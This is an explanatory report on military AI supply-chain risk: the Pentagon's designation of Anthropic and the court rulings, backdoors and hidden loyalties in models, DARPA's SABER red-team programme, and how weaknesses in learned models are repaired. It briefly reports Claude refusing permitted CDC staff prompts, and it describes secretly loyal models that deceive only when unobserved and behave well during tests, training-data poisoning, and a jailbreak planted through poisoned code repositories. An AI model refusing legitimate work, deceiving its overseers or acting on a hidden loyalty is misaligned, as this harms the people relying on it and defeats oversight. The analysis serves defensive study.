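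On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil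 Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, sent Amodei an email about new contract wording, saying "I think we are very close here."

### Access after delivery

Michael had also written the four-page memo behind the designation. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during operations. He added that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain backdoors.

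Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, responded in a declaration that once the company hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. The weights do not change on their own, he said, so Anthropic has to train a new model to change the behaviour. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model before approving it, giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with reference results and human-written answers. According to the declaration, Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon's staff type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

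The government offered no evidence against this account. It dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports. Government lawyers instead argued that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance".

This is technically more plausible, because the TrojAI programme found that ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. But that applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. It cited the company's public criticism and a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the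 company did not object to that use. A supplier that objects to certain missions may have a motive for interfering with them. But a company planning secret sabotage would have little reason to announce its objections and offer to help the customer switch to a competitor, as Amodei did.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law, citing the "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

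The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or "otherwise subvert" a national-security system. On 27 August, district judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, holding that the law covers covert acts and hacks, not a company's openly stated contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had also broken its own regulations, which assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

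The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law at issue, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even without a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

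The two courts can both be right about the definitions, because the laws use different words. They disagree more directly about motive. Lin concluded that the government retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because of the contract dispute. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, argued that "manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive or deceptive acts, and that the government could otherwise apply the label to any contractor that openly enforces lawful restrictions.

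According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority relied on the facts that Anthropic trains the model, could in theory issue updates, and had supplied models that refused some government requests. It did not need to find that Anthropic had secretly changed anything. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review warn that on this reading the government could apply the same label to any software company that can cut off a customer for non-payment. The court did not decide such a case, so this is their extrapolation.

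For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported it, warning that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

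On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought the full court would probably grant the request because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Refusals, withdrawal, updates and hidden behaviour

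The word "risk" covered several different acts in this dispute, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| What a supplier could do | Evidence in the dispute |
|---|---|
| Withdraw service | Hypothetical for a delivered Claude Gov model, which Anthropic cannot shut down |
| Change behaviour through an update | Hypothetical; the Pentagon tests each new model before using it |
| Build in refusals openly | Documented |
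| Build in hidden behaviour | Hypothetical; the government presented no evidence of it |

The best-known refusals occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some of the staff's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. The district court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

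These refusals came from the model and its safeguards, whereas the Pentagon's dispute was about contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms in Claude Gov. If an officer had used the model for a prohibited purpose and it had complied, the company would not have known. The terms could still have caused delays. Michael stated that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander under attack has good reason to reject such an arrangement. That is a reason to choose another supplier even without any sabotage, and Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do so.

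Withdrawal is a greater danger if the supplier runs the model on its own computers, because it can then stop answering the customer's questions at any time or replace the model without delivering anything to the customer. The evidence about Claude Gov therefore does not apply to every AI service a military might buy.

### Secret loyalties

An employee can also sabotage a model without the company's knowledge. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider foreign states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely ones, and the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an engineer. Junior staff work directly with training data and weights and attract less attention than executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. The public stance of Anthropic or a competitor on military work is therefore a poor guide to what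 one of its employees might do.

The most serious long-term threat, in their view, is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one party's interests. Unlike a backdoored model, which waits for a trigger, a secretly loyal model would pursue its goal in many situations and choose when to act. Suppose an intelligence service uses a model that is secretly loyal to a rival state. The model might summarise thousands of reports correctly and understate the rival's missile stocks only when it judged that nobody would check. Testers would have no fixed trigger to look for, and a model that recognised a test could behave well until it ended.

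Banerjee and Aarne think the same poisoning method could create a simple backdoor or bias in a weak model and might teach a more capable one to plan on the attacker's behalf. They doubt that poisoned web pages would be precise enough to create a secret loyalty. But an insider with access to the post-training data, most of which comes from private sources, could tailor the examples to get past the company's filters.

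Their military example is a drone that works normally until its camera detects a particular marking, then malfunctions or fails to attack. An enemy could protect its vehicles by painting the marking on them. The drone needs only an ordinary backdoor, not a secret loyalty, and Banerjee and Aarne consider such a backdoor technically feasible already. The experiments on object detectors only partly support this view, since TrojAI's planted backdoors worked but the Dutch team's were unreliable.

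Banerjee and Aarne concede that sabotage by states is "unlikely at current AI capability levels". They reason that the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI, and that weapons development does not yet depend on AI. By sabotage they mean making a model less capable, so this concession does not cover the backdoored drone. They also concede that secret loyalties are beyond current models, which they think lack the necessary intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation. But they expect models may gain these abilities in the near future, so neither concession is much reassurance about a weapon that will be in service for decades.

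### Models of foreign origin

Congress passed § 3252 in 2010 because it feared that the globalisation of the IT industry had left military networks open to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A model from a rival state fits this description better than Claude does, because that state may be able to pressure the developer.

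Tests can show whether a foreign model has an open political slant. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the State Department has a set of tests for Chinese Communist Party narratives. Banerjee and Aarne regard such a slant as fairly easy to find, because it appears without a trigger. If a model gives slanted answers to one in five questions about Taiwan, the chance that 20 independent questions will reveal at least one is

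1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99.

A backdoor would almost certainly stay dormant during such a test, so passing it is hardly any evidence that a foreign model has not been sabotaged.

The developer's nationality also reveals little about who has influenced the training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories from which DeepSeek took training data for its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safety rules, according to Banerjee and Aarne. The researcher worked alone, apparently without help from inside the company. An American developer that trained on the same repositories could have picked up the same text. The case shows that public data can carry a backdoor into a foreign model, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek sabotages its own models.

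DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it without a connection to the company. DeepSeek then can't cut off the user or change the downloaded copy, but that copy would still contain any backdoor in the weights.

### Safeguards and their limits

Freezing the weights gives a military the same protection with a domestic supplier. The military keeps the delivered copy and decides when to accept a new one, as the Pentagon does with Claude Gov. But freezing also preserves any unwanted refusals or hidden behaviour already in the weights. A frozen model becomes outdated, and each replacement is a new opportunity for sabotage, so the military has to test every one.

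Someone could still swap the frozen copy for a poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, short codes computed from all the weights, which the developer signs at each stage of training. If anyone alters the weights later, the codes no longer match. They worry less about direct changes to the weights because these usually make the model noticeably worse. Crude changes do, but careful edits can plant a backdoor without that effect. A checksum would expose such an edit if someone made it after the signing, but not anything the supplier did before.

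If the government hosts the model itself, the supplier cannot switch it off or read the prompts. But people who run the computers could then sabotage the model, if they have enough access to change it or its instructions. The government also needs its own chips and specialists, and it still depends on the supplier for better models.

Good records of a model's origin list the training data, its sources and everyone who changed the model. If investigators discover a poisoned source, they can use the records to find other models trained on it. Recognising the poison is harder. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared anywhere in the training data, so even complete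 and accurate records might show nothing suspicious. An insider could also falsify the records.

A second supplier helps most against refusals and withdrawal. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". The Treasury removed Claude within about a week, but Maven still relied on it at the military exercise in Morocco in May, according to CBS News. The six-month phase-out and Lin's order of 26 March may partly explain the delay, so it does not show how long it would take to replace Claude in an emergency.

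The military can also compare the outputs of models from two suppliers. Suppose two detectors normally disagree about 50 of 1,000 vehicles. If a backdoor makes one of them miss a marked tank that the other detects, the tank becomes the 51st disagreement, and staff who examine every disagreement will find it. The military has to run both models and pay people to look at the 51 cases. But if both suppliers trained on the same poisoned pictures, both detectors may miss the tank, and it won't be among the disagreements the staff examine.

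## DARPA's SABER programme for attacking AI vehicles and drones in field tests

An army can look for faults in an AI vehicle or drone by attacking the finished machine and recording what goes wrong, since inspecting the model can't rule out hidden faults. DARPA started the SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in 2025 to do this in field exercises. DARPA plans for a red team to combine printed objects, crafted inputs, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, such as jamming and sensor interference. No results appear to be public as of December 2026.

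### Why DARPA wanted field tests

DARPA set up the programme mainly because attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", according to its web page, DARPA's *SABER*, so the risk to weapons in the field is largely unknown. Most researchers gave the attacker the model's weights and full control over its input, which an opponent on a battlefield would rarely have.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), therefore treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks could achieve in practice. RAND's desert test supports this view, since its patches worked on a computer but failed outdoors. But the bound applies to one attack at a time, and an opponent who combines several might do better than the laboratory results suggest. The war in Ukraine has not settled the question either,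 because nobody has published measurements of how well the tyres and stripes work.

The Pentagon has long tested cybersecurity in set phases, from defining requirements to a mock attack. In a presentation to bidders, also called *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, Bastian (2025), the army officer who manages SABER, argued that the Pentagon had no comparable process for AI. He said it lacked suitable tools, a test ground, attack procedures and rules for certifying a red team.

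### The two exercises

SABER is due to last 24 months, with one nine-month exercise for a ground vehicle and another for a drone.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive across rough terrain to a set point | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Colour and thermal cameras, lidar, radar, satellite navigation | Colour and thermal cameras |
| Red team's aim | Reduce average speed | Reduce the share of successful missions |
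| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), one bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, and DARPA did not correct this. The bidder also asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, and DARPA replied that the red team would have to consider several.

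Each exercise consists of four experiments lasting about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. Contractors develop the attack tools, a government red team uses them, and other research groups provide the vehicles and drones. The exercise also includes the system that retrains the models, so the red team can try to poison new training data. DARPA promised to test such poisoning but did not guarantee that the vehicle's developers would train on any particular poisoned file.

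According to the call for proposals, the red team would receive no passwords, model weights or pre-installed backdoors before an attack. DARPA later told bidders that it would try four levels of access: white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model. A hidden-box attacker presumably can't even send the model trial inputs or see its outputs. Comparing the four levels could show how well secrecy protects a real vehicle. RAND measured the effect of secrecy only on a small classifier with tiny pictures.

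A person will supervise the machines, and DARPA also plans to assess how attacks affect that person's decisions. The exercises could therefore measure how often a supervisor notices an attack in time, which most laboratory studies don't do. They cover only models that interpret sensor data, so they won't test language models like the software that answers questions in Maven.

### How DARPA scores the red team

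Bastian's hypothesis is that a red team with the new tools can assess AI systems more effectively than a team without them. DARPA does not plan to count the weaknesses that each team finds. Its score, called AI red team effectiveness, is

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C).

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The three θ values set the importance of each part and add up to 1. A higher R means a more damaging, quicker or cheaper attack.

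Suppose performance has a weight of 0.5, and time and cost have 0.25 each. In the first experiment, an attack slows the vehicle from 20 km/h to 16, so P = 0.8, and both T and C are 0.6. The score is

1 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43.

DARPA wants the score to be 10% above this baseline by month three, 20% by month six and 40% by month nine. In this example, the 40% target would be 2.0. The red team could reach it by slowing the vehicle to 8 km/h, which lowers P to 0.4, or by carrying out the original attack in a third of the time and at a third of the cost, without slowing the vehicle any further. Readers of a SABER result therefore need all three parts of the score.

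For the drone, P should be the mission success rate under attack divided by the normal success rate. Bastian's slides use the failure rate as the numerator, probably by mistake, since this would give more successful attacks lower scores. DARPA may change the θ values between exercises, which would prevent direct comparison of the vehicle and drone scores.

Another weakness in the test of the hypothesis is that the red team's baseline is its own first attempt, made with existing tools in month one. The team uses the new tools afterwards, but by month nine it will also know the vehicle much better, so some of the improvement may come from practice. A second team that kept the existing tools throughout would separate the two effects, but DARPA's published plans don't include one.

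### How one attack can help another

SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes Bastian as saying there are "more areas of vulnerability than just the model". His slides mark eight points where an opponent could interfere, from the scenery in front of the sensors to the training database and the finished model. Different specialists work on these points, and someone who designs patches may know little about jamming or breaking into a database. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said researchers had not fully explored how an adversary could combine such attacks to cause real harm.

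Computer intrusion can make a physical attack more effective. If an intruder copies the model's weights, the designers of a patch no longer have to rely on transfer from a substitute model. Say a patch designed without the weights works 10% of the time and one designed with them works 60% of the time. If the intrusion succeeds in 30% of attempts, and the attacker otherwise falls back on the weaker patch, the overall success rate is

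0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25,

or two and a half times the rate without the intrusion. An intruder might instead corrupt the training data so that the model does badly in one kind of terrain and still performs well on the test range. DARPA gives this as an example of an attack it wants to see.

Jamming can make a decoy more effective by cutting off the pilot who might have recognised it as fake. The second exercise uses this situation because developers are adding autonomy to drones so that they can keep operating without a pilot. An attacker may also need to combine attacks to defeat sensor fusion.

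An attack that combines several steps can also be unreliable. If it needs three independent steps and each works half the time, all three will work only 12.5% of the time. Every extra step takes time and money, which lowers the red team's score.

DARPA excludes attacks that bypass the AI. Altering the model's weights to change how a vehicle steers is allowed, for example, but taking over the steering directly isn't. This keeps the exercises focused on weaknesses that ordinary security tests don't cover. It also means SABER can't answer RAND's objection that an intruder with access to the model could do more damage by simpler means.

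### Contracts and missing results

The three public awards are worth about $12.6 million in total. HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026) lists a BAE Systems contract worth up to $3,888,370, running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, and records 51 bids for it. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). On 4 May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract. Kitware is developing physical attacks and will take part in field tests, with Scientific Systems Company contributing experience in autonomous systems.

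DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense" and that making the tested systems more robust was outside its scope, so the headline about defending military AI is somewhat misleading. The red team will share its findings with the developers, who can fix the problems themselves.

DARPA had planned to begin the programme in November 2025. If the schedule instead started with BAE's contract in February 2026, the first three ground experiments would have fallen in June, August and November 2026, with the fourth due in February 2027 and the drone exercise starting a month later. There is no public confirmation that any of them has taken place. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication, so the lack of public information is not evidence that the attacks worked or that they failed.

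Bastian told SIGNAL Media that the army should thoroughly red-team ground vehicles before putting them into formations with soldiers. In October 2026, four RACER vehicles searched for simulated enemy forces at Fort Knox, Kentucky, moving and detecting targets autonomously while a person approved any shot. The testers think such vehicles are ready for use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, but no red-team results for them are public.

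In related work outside the programme, a robotics centre at West Point and the contractor Concurrent Technologies are building a tool that tries to steal models to find out which designs and training methods leave them most vulnerable to theft, as described in ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool*. The results could help show how much an attacker gains from an intrusion.

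### GARD and the trial in Australia

DARPA's earlier programme, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), began in 2019 and concentrated on defences. Its researchers looked for ones that would work against broad classes of attack, including new ones. GARD also supported public software for testing defences and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in ordinary scenes, so that researchers could compare defences on the same models and images. SABER tests complete machines in the field, where an attack can fail because of glare or succeed because someone broke into a database. The two programmes complement each other, since a defence that does well on GARD's images still has to work on a moving vehicle, and SABER's red team can show where new defences are needed.

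A field trial called TORVICE had already taken place under AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Janes (2024) reports that it ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Britain sent two Viking robotic vehicles, and the United States sent a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with an autonomy system developed by the US Army. Australian scientists attacked the vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation. According to the military magazine CONTACT, the vehicles ran practice missions such as long-range strikes but carried no weapons.

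*DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) quotes Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official, who called this rigorous red-teaming of the AI systems. The published descriptions mention neither adversarial patches nor poisoned data, and false satellite signals can mislead a vehicle whether or not it uses a learned model. The trial therefore does not contradict DARPA's later claim that nobody had demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. The partners published no success rates, so we can't tell how well the vehicles withstood the attacks.

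### What a red-team result can establish

A successful attack proves that the tested version has a weakness under the test conditions and with the access the red team had. If a hidden-box attack, made without seeing the model's internals, stops a vehicle in both rain and sunshine, the army has an urgent problem. If the red team used the model's full weights, the weakness is still worth fixing but less alarming, because an enemy would have to steal the weights first.

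A failed attack proves much less. An attack that works 14% of the time would still fail 20 times in a row in about 5% of tests, because

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The red team has only a week for each experiment, so it may not manage many more runs than that for every attack, and runs on the same ground in the same weather are not fully independent. As with the dogfighting policies, the worst result the team finds is only a lower bound on how badly the machine can fail.

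The results may not apply to other weapons either. Bastian argues that the attack procedures should carry over to new systems because the vehicle and the drone differ enough in viewpoint, movement and sensors. Some probably will, such as a method of printing without glare, but the success rates are less likely to, because attacks transfer unevenly between models. Even for the tested vehicle, a result can become outdated when engineers retrain the model. DARPA hopes to hand the toolkit to the Pentagon's test office and Cyber Command, among others, and they could repeat the attacks after each update.

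Planners can also learn little about other dangerous failures from a low average speed. A vehicle that an attacker lures into an ambush at full speed could have a normal speed score. The time and cost in R are those of an American team with American contractors, and an enemy might need more or less time and money. The score also does not include the chance that an enemy will attempt the attack, which planners have to estimate from intelligence.

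In war, a crew may not know that an attack has happened. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* warns that ordinary malfunctions and deliberate attacks are hard to tell apart, which could lead a government to blame the wrong cause or the wrong country. SABER's red team will know which failures it caused. If it records these and the machine's ordinary failures, investigators could look for differences. RAND also found that merely seeming vulnerable can weaken a country's credibility with allies and adversaries, which gives the Pentagon a reason to keep bad results secret even after it has fixed the problem.

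## How these weaknesses differ from software bugs and from ordinary deception

When a red team stops an AI vehicle, the developers have to find out why and fix the problem. Their options depend on whether the cause was a programmer's mistake, a convincing decoy or a weakness in the learned model itself.

| | Software bug | Classic decoy | Learned model's weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the flaw lies | In written rules, such as the Uber car's rule for discarding a pedestrian's past movement | In what an observer concludes from a true picture, as with the inflatable tanks of 1944 | In the weights, often because of what the training data contained or left out |
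| What access an attacker needs | A way to send data to the software, and often a break-in | A place where the observer will look | Control of the scene for evasion, of the data for poisoning, or of the weights for tampering |
| How people find it | Programmers trace a failure back through the code | An observer looks more closely or uses another sensor | A search turns up inputs that make the model fail, as with KataGo |
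| How people repair it | A programmer rewrites the faulty code | Staff learn to recognise the copy | Engineers retrain the model, as RAND did with radar reflectors |
| How people verify the repair | The failed test now passes, and a reviewer can read the change | Observers pick out copies they have not seen before | A red team attacks the new model, which can't rule out other attacks |
| How many units fail together | All units with the faulty version, under the same conditions | All observers who rely on the same view | All units with the model that meet the trigger, and perhaps some with related models |

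Evasion is the attack closest to a classic decoy, because the attacker only has to put something in view. Comiter traces both to the same cause. The German analysts could not visit the site, so they searched photographs for shapes and markings that matched what they knew about tanks, and a detector does much the same with pixels. Evasion and decoys differ in how the mistake is corrected.

### Repair by retraining

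Suppose a drone releases its payload too early because one line of its software reads an altitude in feet as metres. A programmer can trace the error to that line, correct it and repeat the flight in simulation. A reviewer can compare the old and new versions and see that nothing else has changed. Patches sometimes cause new bugs, but the reviewer knows which lines to check.

A detector's answer comes from all its weights together, so when it misses a tank, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers instead add pictures of the tank to the training data and retrain the detector, but they don't choose which weights change.

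A detector with only two features shows what can go wrong. It gives 4 points for a visible turret and 1 for visible tracks, and reports a tank if the score is above 2. The enemy then hides its turrets under metal shells, so the engineers retrain the detector on pictures of these tanks. It now gives 1 point for a turret and 4 for tracks.

| Object | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
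|---|---|---|
| Tank | 5 | 5 |
| Tank with its turret hidden | 1 | 4 |
| Tank with its tracks hidden | 4 | 1 |
| Bulldozer | 1 | 4 |

The detector now finds tanks with hidden turrets. But the enemy can hide a tank by covering its tracks, which didn't work before, and bulldozers cause false alarms. Giving 2.5 points to each feature would catch both kinds of covered tank, but a bulldozer would also score 2.5 and cause a false alarm. No other choice of points would help, because a bulldozer and a tank with a hidden turret look identical to this detector. A real detector uses far more features and can often distinguish the two, so fixing a weakness like this usually causes fewer new errors.

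In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, Saltini (2024) warns that making an AI system more resilient often reduces its performance, and that fixing one weakness may make others worse. She gives no measurements, and the experiments support her claims to different degrees. RAND's radar detector recovered almost completely after retraining, though nobody tested it against new arrangements of reflectors. In Go, the retrained programs resisted the attacks they had trained on but lost to new ones.

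Adversarial training, which targets a whole class of attacks, reduced the digit classifier's error rate on attacked images to 17.9%. That result is from a small network in 2014, so it is little evidence of how well hardened image classifiers resist attacks now.

### RAND's comparison with wartime radar

Zhang and colleagues were more optimistic about repair in 2022, writing that once someone has detected an attack, it is "often trivial" to update the model against that specific example, since most countermeasures are software patches. This is compatible with Saltini's warning, because the engineers in the tank example did solve the problem they knew about. Whether such fixes are enough depends on how quickly the enemy can find the next attack and how long the defender takes to notice it.

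Zhang and colleagues at RAND compare this contest with the Second World War, when the Allies and the Axis kept developing radars, radios and devices to defeat them. Both sides used equipment that they knew the enemy might defeat. In the researchers' account, it was important to recognise quickly that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a new one. They expect a war between AI systems to go the same way, with frequent failures on both sides and an advantage for whoever reacts faster.

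They also estimate that engineers would need days to weeks to develop a patch or another countermeasure, that installing new software would take hours, and that training personnel would take weeks. They give no estimate for detecting the attack, because that depends on luck, how often people spot-check the results, and whether statistical alerts are in place.

Suppose a defender needs 30 days to notice an attack, seven to develop a patch and half a day to install it. The attack works for 37.5 days. Developing the patch twice as fast would save 3.5 days, but noticing the attack twice as fast would save 15. The earlier calculation for Ukraine, in which a week of retraining left a detector out of date 23% of the time, assumed that the engineers knew about each new pattern immediately. If they take 30 days to notice it and the enemy changes the pattern every 30 days, the pattern will already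 have changed by the time each patch arrives.

The comparison with radar is also weakest when it comes to noticing an attack. Noise jamming shows up on a radar screen, so the operator knows that something is wrong, but a detector that misses a tank just shows an ordinary field. In a war, operators may get some warning, for example when losses rise on a road that the detector reports as empty, but by then the attack has already worked.

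Soldiers may distrust a model that has failed them, even after engineers have patched it. Zhang and colleagues suggest the military may be able to deal with this by changing its tactics and procedures. For instance, a unit could send a person to check a sample of the fields the detector marks as empty, which would also shorten the time to detection.

### Keeping an attack secret

Whether a weakness can be repaired affects what an army should do when it discovers an attack that works. If an intelligence agency finds a bug in widely used software, it can report the bug so the maker can patch it, or keep it secret for use as a weapon. The US National Security Agency kept EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers, secret. Others obtained it and used it in the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, and critics blamed the agency for not reporting the flaw.

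Comiter argues that a software bug is usually unknown but easy to fix once someone reports it, whereas everyone knows that learned models have weaknesses but nobody knows how to remove them. In his view, an army may therefore lose little by exploiting such a weakness rather than reporting it, since a report wouldn't lead to a fix and an enemy could exploit the weakness anyway.

If the RAND researchers are right about specific attacks, Comiter's argument applies only to the general method. Everyone may know that patterns can fool detectors, but a pattern that fools this year's detector, like a secret software bug, is valuable only until the other side discovers it. Once the other side has photographed the pattern, it can retrain its detector. An army would therefore have good reason to save the pattern for an important operation.

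Comiter does see a danger if the army or its allies use a similar model, because an enemy that recovers the pattern could use it against them. This could easily happen with drones whose makers started from the same open-source vision model. An attacker should therefore test a new pattern on its own detectors before using it and, if the pattern fools them, retrain them first.

### Checking a repair

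After a programmer corrects the altitude error, the test that exposed it should pass. The reviewer can also reason about untested cases. For example, if the corrected line converts feet to metres properly, it will do so at both 300 and 317 feet.

Engineers can show that a retrained detector finds the tank its predecessor missed, but they can't test every sticker that might fool it. A black-and-white sticker of 20 by 20 squares can have 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10¹²⁰. A conventional program with 400 yes-or-no inputs has just as many possible combinations, but a programmer can often read the code and show that it treats large groups of them alike. Nobody can read a detector's millions of weights in this way.

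Retraining also changes weights that had nothing to do with the original mistake, so the engineers have to repeat their ordinary tests, including those for vehicles that the enemy never disguised. In the tank example, the new detector would get a perfect score on a test that contained only tanks with hidden turrets. The engineers would find the errors that retraining introduced only if they also tested the detector on bulldozers and on tanks with hidden tracks.

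The best available check is to have a red team search for new attacks against the repaired model. If a search that took an hour before the repair now takes a month, the repair has made attacks harder to find, even if the red team eventually succeeds. If the red team finds nothing, it may have looked in the wrong place. Backdoor scans have the same limit, since TrojAI's scanners could miss triggers unlike those they were trained on.

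### Shared failure

Armies expect some of their equipment to fail and send extra units to make up for it. This works well if the units fail independently. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones, and each has a 5% chance of failing for its own reasons, such as a loose cable or a weak battery. The average number of failures is

1,000 × 0.05 = 50,

and the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from the average, is

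√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7.

In about two operations out of three, between 43 and 57 drones will fail. A planner can count on about 950 of them.

By contrast, a flaw in a model that all the drones share can make many of them fail for the same reason. Suppose the enemy has painted a trigger on the trucks that 400 of the 1,000 drones are searching for, and the trigger works every time. All 400 fail, as do about 30 of the other 600 for ordinary reasons. If every drone encounters the trigger, all 1,000 fail.

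Sending more drones doesn't help if they all run the model that the trigger fools, because they will all miss the truck. If their faults were independent and each drone missed the truck 5% of the time, two drones would both miss it only 0.25% of the time (0.05²).

The average failure rate may give no warning. Imagine one fleet in which the drones fail independently 5% of the time and another in which all 1,000 drones fail together in one operation out of 20 and none fail in the other 19. Both have an average failure rate of 5%. If r is the correlation between the failures of any two drones, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for all or none, the standard deviation is

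√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 999r)).

If each of 1,000 drones has a 5% chance of failing, and r is the correlation between any two drones' failures, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 7 for r = 0 and 218 for r = 1. Even r = 0.01, which nobody would notice in a test with a few drones, gives 23. A fleet can therefore look reliable in small tests and still have a much greater chance of many drones failing together than it would if failures were independent.

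Ordinary software and learned models can both fail in many places at once. NotPetya spread through many computers because they ran the same vulnerable software. Comiter uses the term "monocultures" for the equivalent in AI, where many organisations rely on one supplier's model and one successful attack works against them all. He also sees an advantage, since a specialised supplier may be able to spend more on protecting its model. Companies that build their own models limit the damage from any one attack, but they can't pool their money and expertise.

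An army could split its fleet between two models. Suppose 200 of the 400 drones that meet the trigger run a second model. If the attack doesn't transfer to that model, about 10 of the 200 fail for ordinary reasons, and total failures fall from 430 to 240. If the attack transfers 40% of the time, the total is about 316. If it always transfers, the total stays at 430. Buying different brands of drone may therefore protect an army less than a planner would expect if the makers retrain the same open-source model or use the same military data set.

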